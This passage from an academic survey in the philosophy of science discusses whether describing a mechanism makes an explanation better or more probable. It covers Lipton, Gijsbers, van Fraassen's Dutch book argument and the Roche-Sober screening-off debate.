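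Levy concedes that Hodgkin and Huxley never set out this picture explicitly, which is the weak point in his reading. Still, he and Craver agree that the equations don't explain why voltage changes the membrane's permeability. The channels are the missing part of that explanation. But Hodgkin and Huxley had already explained why a membrane with this kind of permeability produces an impulse, and knowing how a channel twists open adds very little to that. Levy's version is also mechanistic, because it describes gates and ions and shows how their activities add up. So the case is better evidence against demanding molecular detail than against demanding a mechanism.

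### Explanations that leave the mechanism out

On Woodward's account, an explanation must answer what he calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions. For example, a good explanation of why a plant died should let us work out whether it would have lived with more water. We can answer such questions with a model that describes very little of what goes on inside a system, so Woodward's account doesn't require a mechanism. *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (2020) argues similarly that psychological models of how people recognize and categorize objects can meet the standards for explanation without being mechanistic.

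A standard example is the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without mentioning molecules. Siegel and Craver imagine a girl called Anna whose balloon pops while she is heating it with a hair dryer. The law helps explain why, because we can use it to estimate how much less the balloon would have expanded if she had heated it less. Siegel and Craver accept this explanation and Woodward's test for which causes are relevant. But if Anna asks why gases expand when heated, she needs to hear about the molecules, because the law only states more precisely the fact she wants explained.

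They distinguish between explaining an event by what led up to it and explaining a system's behavior by its parts. The mapping requirement applies only to the second kind. This deals with the gas law, but it also makes the requirement much narrower than a claim that all good explanations describe mechanisms. Semmelweis's explanation of the deaths in Vienna, for instance, can be good without any account of how the fever develops in the body.

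An example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam seems to challenge the requirement even where it applies. *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975) describes a board with a square hole one inch across and a round hole one inch in diameter. A rigid square peg, fifteen-sixteenths of an inch on each side, goes through the square hole but not the round one. The reason is geometrical, since the peg measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner and is too wide for the round hole. In principle, a physicist could also work out the result from the position and velocity of every particle in the peg and the board. Putnam thought this calculation would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all, because it would bury the relevant facts among countless irrelevant ones.

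The geometrical explanation also covers more cases. It holds for both steel and wooden pegs, and it implies that a peg two-thirds of an inch wide would fit through both holes. We would have to redo the calculation for each new peg. But the peg and the board are parts too, and their shapes and rigidity account for what happens when someone pushes one against the other. Putnam's example therefore shows that the best explanation needn't refer to the smallest parts, but it doesn't show that explanations can do without parts. And if someone asks why the peg is rigid, the answer has to mention the forces between its molecules.

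Robert Batterman and Collin Rice go further in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), which discusses a computer model of a fluid in which particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid and collide according to a few simple rules. Real molecules don't move on a grid, but at large scales the model fluid flows as real fluids do. In a pipe, for example, it moves fastest along the middle and more slowly toward the walls. Batterman and Rice think the model helps explain this pattern even though it describes real molecules very badly. In their view, the explanation depends on a mathematical demonstration that most small-scale details make no difference, so that water, oil and the artificial particles all flow in the same way.

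The model does share some features with real fluids. For example, its particles affect only their neighbors, and their collisions conserve momentum. A defender of the mapping requirement could say that these are the features that map onto the mechanism. Batterman and Rice reply that a list of shared features leaves out the most important part of the explanation, which is why everything else is irrelevant. This is a fair point if the question is why such different fluids flow alike, because even an accurate description of the molecules in one fluid wouldn't answer it. The grid is much less useful for explaining how water gets through a particular pipe.

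Carl Craver and David Kaplan answered such criticisms in *Are More Details Better?* (2020), arguing that only relevant details improve an explanation and that relevance depends on the contrast being explained. To explain why the peg passes through the square hole and not the round one, we need its shape and rigidity, and adding the positions of its atoms doesn't improve the explanation. If two models differ only in how many of the relevant details they include, the model with more of them explains more.

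This reply handles the peg well, but it would be hard to deny that relevant details help, so the interesting question is which details are relevant. By Woodward's test, a supposed cause is relevant if changing it while keeping everything else fixed changes the effect. The test is harder to apply to parts, because nobody can change what a system's parts are doing without also changing the system. Siegel and Craver say that philosophers still need a theory of when parts are relevant.

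### Whether a satisfying explanation is a good one

In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how well people judge their own grasp of mechanisms. They asked 16 Yale graduate students to rate how well they understood devices such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks, and then to write out, step by step, how some of the devices work. When the students rated themselves again, their ratings fell. Further experiments with other groups gave the same result. The fall was much smaller, or absent, when people had to name capital cities, describe how to bake cookies or retell the plot of a film.

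People overrate their understanding of mechanisms in particular. Rozenblit and Keil suggest that this is partly because many parts of a device are visible. Someone who could work out how a zipper closes by looking at one may think they already know. People may also mistake knowing the names of the parts for knowing what the parts do, a mistake Craver warns scientists about.

Later research has supported the basic effect but not a more ambitious claim based on it. An earlier study reported that people took more moderate political positions after trying to explain how a policy would work. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio tried to replicate this in three preregistered experiments with 1,054 participants in all, published in 2021. People again reported understanding the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their positions were no more moderate.

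Other experiments concern explanations that other people provide. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by a good or bad explanation. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble taking another person's point of view. The bad one was that they make more mistakes when judging what other people know, which restates the finding. Some versions of each explanation also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobes, which added nothing to the reasoning.

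The 81 participants without training in neuroscience found good explanations more satisfying than bad ones, but the irrelevant neuroscience made the bad explanations much more satisfying to them. It also swayed 22 students taking a course in cognitive neuroscience. Similarly, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that although blood flow in the brain increases when people perform mental tasks, this doesn't mean the increase explains how they perform them.

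Other researchers have repeated this result, though the effect varies a lot between studies. Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, replicated it and found that pictures of brains added nothing. Elizabeth Bennett and Peter McLaughlin later combined 60 experiments in a meta-analysis, *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy*. The average effect was modest but clear. It was stronger when researchers asked people how satisfied they were or how well they understood than when they asked whether an argument was convincing.

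In *The seductive allure is a reductive allure* (2016), Emily Hopkins, Deena Weisberg and Jordan Taylor tested whether neuroscience is unusual in making explanations more appealing. They wrote explanations of findings from six fields, ranging from physics to social science. Some versions included irrelevant information about smaller parts or more basic processes, such as neuroscience in an explanation from psychology. Participants tended to find these versions better across the sciences, so the appeal of neuroscience seems to be one case of a general preference for lower-level detail.

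Craver and Kaplan say that the kind of detail added in these experiments does not improve an explanation. People who enjoy it are responding to the appearance of a mechanism. The results therefore give no reason to doubt that relevant details improve understanding, but they suggest that the feeling of understanding is a poor test of which details are relevant. Training may help. Weisberg and colleagues also tested 48 people with advanced training in neuroscience or related fields. Irrelevant neuroscience did not make bad explanations more satisfying to them, and it made good explanations less satisfying.

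## The objection that a more detailed account is less likely to be true

Relevant details improve an explanation, but each detail is also something that could be false. Gijsbers builds an objection to Lipton on this fact. If loveliness is a guide to truth, at least some of the features that make explanations lovely should also make them more probable. Gijsbers goes through Lipton's list and finds no feature that does both. For mechanism, the argument runs as follows:

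1. Other things being equal, an explanation that describes a mechanism is lovelier than a vague one.
2. It is lovelier because it has more content. It commits us to particular parts and events that the vague explanation leaves open.
3. Adding content to a hypothesis never makes it more probable, and usually makes it less probable.
4. So the detail that makes the explanation lovelier also makes it less likely to be true.

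Gijsbers isn't sure that the first premise always holds, but grants it for the sake of argument. The third follows from a rule of probability. For any two claims X and Y:

P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

Since P(Y | X) can't be more than 1, X and Y together can't be more probable than X or, by the same reasoning, than Y. If the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.6, and the chance of thunder if it rains is 0.25, the chance of rain with thunder is 0.15. Dark clouds in the morning may raise that chance a lot, but rain, with or without thunder, will still be at least as probable.

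Scientists sometimes choose the safer, less detailed account. Hodgkin and Huxley believed that their nerve fibers were "running down" during an experiment, but, as Aizawa points out, they didn't specify which parts of the cells were changing or how. Any specific account of the decay would have been more likely to be wrong.

The rule applies to any added content, not only to mechanisms. Gijsbers also applies it to scope, since Newton's laws are more likely to hold in the attic than in both the attic and the basement. We have excellent reasons to want theories that cover both, but their greater scope doesn't make them more likely to be true.

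### Red roses and rusted screws

Gijsbers imagines carrying a bunch of red roses and asks why he is carrying these and not something else. The short answer is that he wants to surprise his girlfriend. The long answer is that he wanted to surprise her and bought tickets to *Medea*, then remembered that she loathes Euripides. The theater refused a refund, he had only a few euros left, and these slightly faded roses were the cheapest flowers in the shop.

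The long answer entails the short one, so it can't be more probable. Suppose the short answer has a probability of 0.9, and the long one adds four claims, each with a probability of 0.5 given everything before it. The long answer's probability is then less than 0.06. The short answer remains at least as probable even if Gijsbers tells the story. We may well believe him, because he was there, but his testimony supports the short answer too.

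Gijsbers still thinks the long answer is the better explanation. The short answer is compatible with his carrying theater tickets, a gold ring or an expensive bouquet, while the long one explains why he has cheap roses instead. Gijsbers says the long answer is lovelier for this reason, and not because of the mere fact that it tells us more about the causes. The example therefore shows that precision can improve an explanation while making it less probable, but it doesn't show that mechanism can do the same.

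The opium example has a similar limitation. The claim that opium has a dormative power is more probable than any particular account of how it acts on the nerves, but the account of the nerves is also more precise, and greater precision would have lowered its probability even without a mechanism. To separate mechanism from precision, Gijsbers compares two explanations that he takes to be equally precise. A plane might have crashed because a certain leader of Al Qaida wanted it to, or because seven rusted screws in the left wing broke in flight and the wing fell off. Only the second explanation gives a mechanism. Gijsbers thinks that we can find out which is more likely only by collecting statistics, and that pointing to the mechanism doesn't help. He concludes that there is "no general way to link mechanisms with probability".

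This conclusion is weaker than that of the four-step argument, which makes a detailed mechanism less probable than a vague alternative. The plane crash suggests only that, when two explanations are equally precise, having a mechanism is no guide to which is more probable. It is also hard to tell whether the two explanations are equally precise. Gijsbers offers no way to measure precision, and seven rusted screws in the left wing seem much more specific than a leader's wish. One pair of examples can't rule out a general link between having a mechanism and being probable. But Lipton needs such a link, and he offers only the observation that hypotheses with mechanisms seem to be better supported.

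### Barnes on the evidence for mechanisms

Barnes's 1995 criticism helps explain why that observation might be true even if mechanism has no value as evidence. Walker explains that, in the example of Harry and the dogs, Barnes treats the mechanism as a second hypothesis that we silently add to the first. The bite alone is no lovelier than the childhood memory. It seems lovelier and likelier because we add the independently supported claim that people lash out when hurt. The mechanism that Barnes invents for the childhood story adds detail but no such evidence, so by the conjunction rule the longer story can't be more probable than the childhood story alone.

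Walker, who defends Lipton, considers replacing this mechanism with a more general one, that suppressed anger causes violence. This makes the story more probable, because many childhoods could have made Harry angry, but it tells us less about why he hit this dog. Walker admits that detail improves understanding while lowering probability, and that Barnes's criticism of precision as a virtue succeeds on Barnes's own reading of it. He hopes that loveliness can still guide us to the truth when we consider all the virtues together, even if some of them sometimes lead us away from it. He may be right, but that gives us no reason to count mechanism among the virtues that help.

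Barnes also discusses the seventeenth-century practice of treating a wound by rubbing a "sympathetic powder" on the sword that had caused it. Soldiers treated this way tended to recover faster than those given ordinary medical care. The accepted explanation now is that ordinary care often did harm, whereas the powder treatment left the wound alone. Lipton's followers can say that we reject the hypothesis that the powder healed wounds because it is unlovely, since it replaces one mystery with another. Barnes replies that we reject it because we have extensive evidence against causes that act on a wound from a distance.

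Barnes directs this example at unification, but it also shows how mechanisms can affect probability. The powder hypothesis mentions no mechanism, and we consider it improbable partly because we know of none that could connect the sword to the wound. If we discovered one, the hypothesis would become more credible because we would have learned something about the world. Merely inventing a mechanism wouldn't have the same effect.

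Barnes's second criticism concerns understanding. If some causes produced their effects directly, with no mechanism in between, someone who knew such a cause would understand its effect completely, and a story about a mechanism could not improve on that. According to Walker, Lipton answered that a chaotic, disunified world would be harder to understand than a simple and unified one. Walker adds that we have overwhelming evidence that our world isn't chaotic and disunified. If he is right, we may often be entitled to assume that some mechanism is at work, but not that it is the one we have thought of.

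### Accepting both accounts

Lipton replies to the opium example by arguing that the dormative-power explanation and the deeper one don't compete, so scientists may accept both. This reply is correct but limited. Under the conjunction rule, we can't be more confident in the detailed account than in the bare one, but we can be confident in both. A chemist who has good evidence about how opium acts on the nerves can believe in the mechanism and still believe that opium has a dormative power.

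But accepting the bare account doesn't justify accepting the detailed one. Suppose a cautious chemist accepts only hypotheses with a probability of at least 0.9. If the dormitive power hypothesis has a probability of 0.99 and a particular molecular hypothesis has a probability of 0.4, the chemist should accept the first and keep looking for the mechanism. The molecular hypothesis needs its own evidence, since other molecular hypotheses also describe mechanisms.

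The reply therefore gives up any claim that a mechanism makes an account more credible than the same account without it. That leaves Lipton with cases where an explanation with a mechanism competes with a different explanation without one. The plane crash is such a case, and the reply doesn't address it.

Schupbach, in *On the Logical Structure of Best Explanations*, objects that inference to the best explanation becomes far too narrow if it is limited to competing hypotheses. A doctor considering what caused a patient's Parkinson's disease might propose exposure to pesticides, a genetic susceptibility, both together, or one or the other. These answers don't all compete, and the doctor has to decide how much detail to accept. If the doctor picks the most probable answer, it will always be the vaguest one. If the doctor instead picks the answer that makes the evidence most probable, almost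 any addition that slightly raises this probability will seem worthwhile, however far-fetched.

Schupbach recommends a compromise. Adding a claim Y to an explanation X of the evidence E is worthwhile if:

P(E | X and Y) / P(E | X) > 1 / P(Y | E and X)

The left side is the number of times more probable the evidence becomes when we add Y. The right side is the penalty for adding it, which is large if Y is improbable even given X and the evidence. This rule doesn't make the longer explanation more probable than the shorter one. Schupbach accepts that the best explanation by this standard can be more likely false than true, because he thinks it is sometimes worth risking an error to get a more informative answer. Other compromises are possible, since the probability calculus doesn't determine how much a given amount of information is worth.

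### The sealed box in numbers

The sealed box example shows how far the objection holds. Suppose there is an even chance, before anyone touches the dials, that the box follows the addition rule at all 144 settings. If it does, exactly one kind of mechanism produces the answers. The buyer then tries every setting and gets 144 correct answers.

| Account | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
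| The box follows the rule (A) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| A wheel produces the answers (B) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| A lookup table produces them (C) | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Some other mechanism produces them | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The answers double the probability of every account in the table. The rule is now certain, and the wheel is as probable as the rule was at the start. If the buyer wants the account most likely to be true, A is the right choice, and the wheel's loveliness is no reason to prefer B.

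Schupbach's standard gives the same result. Both A and B make the 144 answers certain, so adding the wheel to the rule multiplies the probability of the evidence by 1. This is less than the factor of 2 (1 divided by 0.5) needed to justify adding it.

This changes if the buyer also hears a click, which again has probability 0.8 if the box contains a wheel and 0.1 otherwise. A box that follows the rule clicks with probability 0.45, so adding the wheel makes the evidence about 1.8 times more probable. The click also raises the wheel's probability to about 0.89, so adding the wheel divides the account's probability by only about 1.1. The wheel is now worth adding, although the rule with a wheel is still less probable than the rule alone.

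The wheel is less probable than the rule because it is specific, not because it is a mechanism. The claim that *some* mechanism produces the answers is as certain as A, since the box must contain a wheel, a table or something else that works. But if we added to A that somebody built the box on a Tuesday, we would lower its probability without describing any mechanism.

The conjunction rule also doesn't settle whether to believe in a wheel or a table, because neither entails the other. Both accounts predicted every answer, so before the click the odds are still 5 to 3 in favor of the wheel, as they were before anyone touched the dials. The odds that the box has a wheel, rather than following the rule without one, are also still even.

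Detail can still distort a comparison between rivals. A wheel of some kind is more probable than a table, but if half of all such wheels are brass, a brass wheel has a probability of 0.25, which is less than the table's 0.3. A fair comparison therefore has to describe both mechanisms in similar detail, as Gijsbers tried to do with the plane crash.

The odds of 5 to 3 might come from the records of a factory that makes five boxes with wheels for every three with tables. This is the kind of statistical evidence Gijsbers asks for, and it resembles Barnes's evidence about how often bites lead to blows.

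## Whether explanatory merit can raise a hypothesis's probability

Factory records can favor the wheel over the lookup table, but they would do so even if nobody cared about explanation. If loveliness is a guide to truth, a hypothesis must also get credit because it would explain the evidence well. One simple way to give it credit is to calculate the probability of each hypothesis by Bayes' theorem, then raise the best explanation's probability slightly and lower its rivals' to match. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that anyone who follows such a rule will accept a set of bets that must lose money.

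### The bonus and the bookmaker

Suppose Ann knows that exactly one of two hypotheses, H1 and H2, is true, and gives each a probability of 1/2. A laboratory is about to run a test that has a 0.8 probability of a positive result if H1 is true and 0.4 if H2 is true. The overall probability of a positive result is therefore 0.6. If the result is positive, the probability of H1 rises to 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, by Bayes' theorem. But H1 would also explain a positive result better than H2 would, so Ann's rule adds a bonus that raises the probability of H1 to 3/4.

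We can treat Ann's probabilities as prices. If she gives an event a probability of 0.6, she considers 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens, and she will buy or sell at that price. A bookmaker knows Ann's rule but knows no more than she does about the hypotheses. He offers her three trades:

1. Before the test, Ann sells him a ticket that pays $1 if H1 is true. The price is 2/3 of a dollar, and they cancel the sale if the result is negative. Ann thinks this is fair, because 2/3 is the probability she now gives H1 on the supposition that the result is positive.
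2. Also before the test, she buys a side ticket that pays 1/12 of a dollar if the result is positive. It costs her 0.6 × 1/12, or $0.05.
3. If the result is positive, she buys back the first ticket at her new price, 3/4 of a dollar.

| Ann's gains and losses ($) | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the ticket on H1 | +2/3 | 0 |
| Buys it back | −3/4 | 0 |
| Pays for the side ticket | −0.05 | −0.05 |
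| Collects on the side ticket | +1/12 | 0 |
| Total | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Ann loses five cents whatever happens, although each trade looked fair to her when she made it. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, or a dynamic Dutch book if it depends on her prices changing over time. Van Fraassen concluded that the bonus is irrational. But as Lange (2020) notes in *Putting explanation back into "inference to the best explanation"*, he allows scientists to accept a theory partly because it explains well, as long as they don't treat this as a reason to think it true.

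Igor Douven has defended the bonus, notably in *Inference to the Best Explanation, Dutch Books, and Inaccuracy Minimisation* (2013). He replies that a rule for changing probabilities can't lose money by itself. Ann also needs rules about which bets to take, and if she can foresee her own bonus, she can see that the trades will lose her money and refuse the first one. He also argues that the bonus may have benefits that outweigh the risk of meeting such a bookmaker. In computer simulations of a coin with an unknown bias, Douven gave the bonus to whichever hypothesis best matched the proportion of heads so far. His rule often gave the true bias a high probability sooner than Bayes' theorem did.

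Scientists rarely have to bet with bookmakers, so the second reply has some force. But the bonus in these simulations goes to hypotheses that fit the tosses already made, so its success is no evidence that a bonus for supplying a mechanism would do as well.

The first reply saves Ann's money but leaves a conflict in her opinions. Before the test, she gives H1 a probability of 2/3 conditional on a positive result, yet she plans to give it 3/4 once she learns that the result is positive. She might try to remove the conflict by pricing the conditional ticket at 3/4 from the start. But that ticket pays a dollar if the result is positive and H1 is true, which is worth $0.40 to her, and refunds the 75 cents if the result is negative, which is worth $0.30, so she would be paying $0.75 for a ticket she values at $0.70. Climenhaga (2017), in *How Explanation Guides Confirmation*, likewise holds that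 bonus rules make a person's probabilities inconsistent even at a single time.

Ann can reach 3/4 more easily by giving H1 a starting probability of 0.6. A positive result then has an overall probability of 0.64, and Bayes' theorem gives H1 a probability of 0.48/0.64, or 3/4. No bookmaker can exploit this, because she adds the credit before the evidence comes in.

### Explanation inside Bayes' theorem

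Many defenders of IBE are compatibilists, who hold that explanatory merit affects a hypothesis's probability through its prior, its likelihood or both, so the hypothesis never needs a separate bonus for explaining well. Lipton, a compatibilist, thought that people often find these probabilities hard to estimate directly and use loveliness as a guide to them. According to Lipton, when we assess a causal explanation, we consider how the mechanism would run from cause to effect, and this helps us judge how probable the cause makes the effect. For example, someone who pictures a wheel turning inside the sealed box can tell that it would probably click.

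Jonathan Weisberg points out that Bayes' theorem allows someone to consider one hypothesis the better explanation and still give it the lower probability. His version of compatibilism therefore puts limits, beyond the theorem, on the priors that a reasonable person may have. Henderson thinks these limits needn't mention explanation, because a Bayesian who sets probabilities reasonably on grounds other than explanation will end up favoring the more explanatory theory.

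Her example, which Lange also uses, is that Mars, Jupiter and Saturn are brightest when they are opposite the Sun in our sky. In Copernicus's system, this follows from the layout of the orbits, however fast the planets move. A planet is opposite the Sun when the Earth passes between them, which is also when the planet is closest to us. In Ptolemy's system, the planets move on smaller circles as they circle the Earth, and the match between brightness and position occurs only if the speeds of those smaller circles agree with the speed of the Sun. Suppose one in a thousand possible combinations of speeds would produce the match. Its likelihood is then 0.001 on Ptolemy's system and 1 on Copernicus's.

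But a follower of Ptolemy could write the right speeds into the theory. If the original system had a prior of 0.5, the amended one has a prior of only 0.0005, but it makes the match certain. Lange objects that both versions are unlovely for the same reason, a suspicious agreement between speeds, yet the compatibilist counts this against the likelihood of the original and the prior of the amended version. This objection seems weak, because the prior multiplied by the likelihood is 0.0005 in both cases, so the agreement counts equally against both versions.

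Lange's better objection is that, on the compatibilist view, the suspicious agreement makes Ptolemy's system both improbable and a poor explanation, but its being a poor explanation does not lower its probability further. Lipton had set out to show that scientists judge hypotheses likely because they are lovely. If loveliness only indicates probability, someone who could determine the probabilities directly would not need it. Salmon concluded that Bayes' theorem makes IBE unnecessary.

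Explanatory merit can also be a misleading guide to probability. The Sun is about 400 times as wide as the Moon and, on average, about 400 times as far away, so they look nearly the same size from Earth. A common cause of both facts would explain this better than coincidence does, but the evidence as a whole favors coincidence. Lange doesn't count this against IBE, since other considerations can outweigh explanatory merit. But the example does refute the simplest form of compatibilism, on which a better explanation always has either a higher prior or a higher likelihood.

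Compatibilism does little to settle the choice between the wheel and the lookup table. The correct answers don't favor either one, and compatibilism gives no reason to assign either a higher prior.

### Roche and Sober's test

William Roche and Elliott Sober turned the suspicion that explanation does no work of its own into a precise claim. Let H be a hypothesis, O an observation, and E the statement that H would explain O if both were true. (E is a claim about explanation here, not the evidence.) Roche and Sober (2014), in *Explanatoriness and evidence*, defend the following equation:

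Pr(H | O and E) = Pr(H | O)

E is the proposition that hypothesis H would explain observation O. Once we know O, learning E doesn't change the probability of H, which means that O screens off E from H.

Roche and Sober present their main example most fully in *Is explanatoriness a guide to confirmation?* A researcher surveys a large random sample of people over 50. She finds that 30% of the sample smoked heavily before they were 50, as did 70% of those who got lung cancer after 50. Joe is over 50 but was not in the sample. Knowing nothing else about him, the researcher should put the probability that he smoked heavily before 50 at about 0.3. When she learns that he got lung cancer after 50, she should raise it to about 0.7.

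She then learns that if Joe smoked heavily and got lung cancer, the smoking would explain the cancer. Roche and Sober think it is clear that she should stay at 0.7. Her estimate depends on how common heavy smoking is among people with lung cancer, and the new information doesn't change that.

The same thing can happen when the probabilities come from a theory. Suppose Jack and Jill are either brother and sister or father and daughter, and Jack has one copy of a rare gene. In either case, genetic theory implies a 0.5 probability that Jill has it too. If we learn that Jack's having the gene would explain Jill's having it, we can tell that he is her father, because brothers don't pass genes to their sisters. But the probability that Jill has the gene is still 0.5.

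Evidence can be useful even when something else screens it off. This morning's air pressure screens off a barometer reading from this afternoon's storm, yet the reading is good evidence for anyone who doesn't know the pressure. Roche and Sober accept this, but they deny that explanatory merit is evidence in itself, which they think a theory of inference built on explanation requires. If people in red vests happened to give more correct answers than other people, a red vest would be evidence of a correct answer, but that would be no reason to build a theory of inference on red vests. Their argument therefore leaves explanatory merit only the indirect evidential role of Lipton's barometer.

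### Whether the survey already relies on explanation

Climenhaga replies that explanation already affects the hypothesis's probability before E is added. The survey is evidence about Joe only if smoking and lung cancer are causally connected, whether because smoking causes cancer, cancer causes smoking, or something else causes both. If there were no connection, the pattern in the sample would be a fluke, and we should not expect it to continue.

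Suppose the researcher is 90% sure that there is a connection. Given Joe's cancer, the probability that he smoked heavily is 0.7 if there is a connection and 0.3, the same as for anyone else, if there isn't. Her overall estimate is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, and learning that a connection exists raises it to 0.7.

Roche and Sober answer that a correlation can persist without any causal connection. In an example of Sober's, bread prices in Britain and the sea level in Venice both rise for two centuries, for unrelated reasons. A day with above-average bread prices is therefore likely to have an above-average sea level too, and not by chance. Climenhaga thinks that bread prices are evidence about the sea level only because they are evidence of the approximate date, and that they would add nothing if we already knew the date. Roche and Sober say that there are similar examples that depend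 on place instead of time.

The size of the sample probably matters more than bread prices. In a survey of 20 people, a fluke is a serious possibility, and learning that smoking causes cancer would help rule it out. Roche and Sober assume a large random sample, which already makes a fluke very improbable. Climenhaga grants that the estimates with and without the causal claim both approach the observed frequency as data accumulate. A causal explanation can therefore strengthen an inference from a small sample, but it adds less as the sample grows.

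So far this concerns the general claim that smoking causes cancer. Roche and Sober's E is about one person, which gives Climenhaga more trouble, because E can also count against the hypothesis that the person smoked. If smoking never causes cancer, and E is true of a man who has cancer, then he can't have smoked. To remove this complication, Climenhaga changes the case so that only smoking could give the man cancer. But then, as Roche and Sober point out, anyone who knows that he has cancer can be certain that he smoked. The probability that he smoked is 1 with or without E, so the altered case satisfies their equation.

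### Explanations that steady a probability

Kevin McCain and Ted Poston accept Roche and Sober's verdict about Joe but deny that it makes explanation irrelevant. They argue that an explanation can make a probability more resilient, meaning less likely to change in response to misleading evidence, even if it doesn't alter the probability itself.

In their example, an urn contains 1,000 "x-spheres", some blue and some red. Sally and Tom watch someone draw ten at random, five of each color, and put them back. Both give a probability of 0.5 that the next sphere will be blue. But Sally also knows that, because of their atomic structure, x-spheres cause an enormous explosion unless the two colors are present in equal numbers. The next ten spheres are all blue. If Tom follows the proportion drawn so far, he will raise his probability to 15/20, or 0.75, but Sally should stay at 0.5.

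Roche and Sober agree that Sally's probability is more resilient, but they attribute this to her knowledge that unequal numbers would cause an explosion. Given that knowledge, her also having an explanation adds nothing. We can check this by imagining a third observer who has counted 500 spheres of each color but knows nothing about their atoms. Ten blue spheres in a row shouldn't change this observer's probability either.

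In a later reply, *The Evidential Impact of Explanatory Considerations*, McCain and Poston say that Roche and Sober draw a false distinction, because on a causal view of explanation, knowing what unequal numbers would cause is the same as having the explanation. McCain and Poston think the screening-off test merely stops us from counting the same facts twice. That may be true of Sally, since she knows the proportions through the explanation. But the observer who counted the spheres got the same resilience without the explanation, so the resilience comes from the information about the urn.

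The two sides disagree in the same way about an example from physics. McCain and Poston say that Einstein's general theory of relativity became more probable when physicists discovered that it explained a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit. Roche and Sober reply that the theory logically implies the orbit, so the orbit has a probability of 1 given the theory, and this accounts for all the support the orbit provides. A physicist may not notice the implication until someone works out the explanation, and may then become more confident in the theory. Roche and Sober attribute that confidence to the implication, but for McCain and Poston, knowing the implication may amount to having the explanation.

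Whoever is right about Sally, her case gives no reason to believe in a mechanism. She already knows how x-spheres behave, and this knowledge makes her probability for the next sphere's color more stable. The example doesn't show that explaining something makes her theory of x-spheres more probable.

### A blond hair and the light quantum

Marc Lange offers cases in which E does seem to raise the probability of H. In one, a thief has stolen a jewel from a safe, and the police find a single blond hair inside. Jones is one of several blond suspects. The hair may have come from the thief, or it may have got there some other way. The police then learn that if Jones was the thief, that would explain why the hair is blond, because he would have left it there.

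Roche and Sober (2019), in *Inference to the Best Explanation and the Screening-Off Challenge*, find it strange to count the fact that Jones's guilt would explain the hair as evidence against him. This fact rules out one way Jones could be guilty, which is that he was the thief but the hair came from someone else. Lange (2020), in *What Inference to the Best Explanation Is Not*, answers that this fact is also evidence about the other suspects. If Jones would have left the hair had he been the thief, then another thief would probably have left it too.

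Suppose, using invented numbers, that before anyone finds the hair, Jones has a probability of 0.2 of being the thief, the other blond suspects have 0.2 between them, and people with other hair colors have 0.6. If the hair came from the thief, Jones's probability rises to 0.5. If the hair has nothing to do with the theft, his probability stays at 0.2. Anything that makes it more probable that the thief left the hair, whoever the thief was, therefore raises Jones's probability from 0.2 toward 0.5. On Lange's reading of the case, E does this.

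Lange's other example is the hypothesis that all light behaves as if it comes in separate packets, or quanta. In the early twentieth century, this hypothesis correctly predicted the spectrum of a hot, perfectly black body. It also made a prediction about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Einstein and a few others thought that light might behave this way because it really was made of quanta, so they had reason to expect that a hypothesis that succeeded with the spectrum would also succeed with the photoelectric effect. Most physicists thought that light was a wave and that any match with the quantum hypothesis would be a coincidence, so for them one success gave no reason to expect another. Lange concludes that the spectrum supported the hypothesis more strongly for someone who thought the hypothesis could explain the spectrum.

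Roche and Sober object that a common cause doesn't always make a match more probable. Identical essays from two students normally suggest that they copied from each other or from the same source. But if students who copy together would avoid a certain passage, and students who work alone often include it, then finding the passage in both essays favors separate work. Lange agrees that whether a match favors a common cause depends on background knowledge of this kind. He adds that physicists had such knowledge, since unexpected matches between two things had often turned out to have a common cause.

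By this point the two sides had moved closer together. In their 2019 paper, Roche and Sober say that their equation holds in many realistic cases where we have frequency data, but that they never meant it to hold in every possible case. They also allow for realistic exceptions. A defender of IBE could therefore accept the equation and still think that explanation matters when frequency data are missing.

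The paper also extends the argument from explaining something to explaining it best. Suppose Jones is now a patient with an inflamed chest lining and a rash across the cheeks. Lupus could have caused both, or flu could have caused the inflammation and a rare condition called Bloom's disease the rash. In Roche and Sober's invented data, 9% of people with both symptoms have lupus, and another 9% have both flu and Bloom's disease. Lupus is the more unified explanation, but a doctor who notices this should still put its probability at 9%.

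Roche and Sober list mechanism among the virtues philosophers have proposed, and their argument applies to any virtue that one hypothesis can have while the frequencies remain equal. Suppose researchers work out how lupus causes both symptoms, while nobody knows how Bloom's disease causes the rash. Lupus now has the better mechanism. But 9% of people with these symptoms still have lupus, the same percentage as have the other combination, so the doctor has no more reason than before to diagnose lupus.

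### Credit from similar explanations

Lange also proposes that a hypothesis gains credit if it offers the kind of explanation that similar facts have turned out to have. He gives up the idea that some features always make an explanation both better and more probable.

Suppose several people fall ill with the same uncommon symptom, and investigators find that they all ate the same tainted food. If another group then falls ill together, the earlier discovery gives some support to the hypothesis that their illnesses also have a common cause. Lange thinks the discovery about the food could even have given a little support to Copernicus's hypothesis, which traced similar motions of several planets to one cause, the motion of the Earth.

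Lange shows that this requires no bonus. Let H be the new hypothesis, and let C be the statement that the fact in question has a certain kind of explanation, the kind that H would provide. Let X be the discovery that some other fact has an explanation of this kind. Three conditions are enough:

- H entails C.
- X makes C more probable.
- X affects H only through C, so that once we know whether C is true, X makes no further difference.

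It follows from the probability calculus that:

Pr(H | X) − Pr(H | not X) = [Pr(H | C) − Pr(H | not C)] × [Pr(C | X) − Pr(C | not X)]

Both brackets on the right are positive, so X makes H more probable. The second condition is the disputable one. It holds only for someone who thinks the two facts probably have similar explanations, and logic alone doesn't require that belief.

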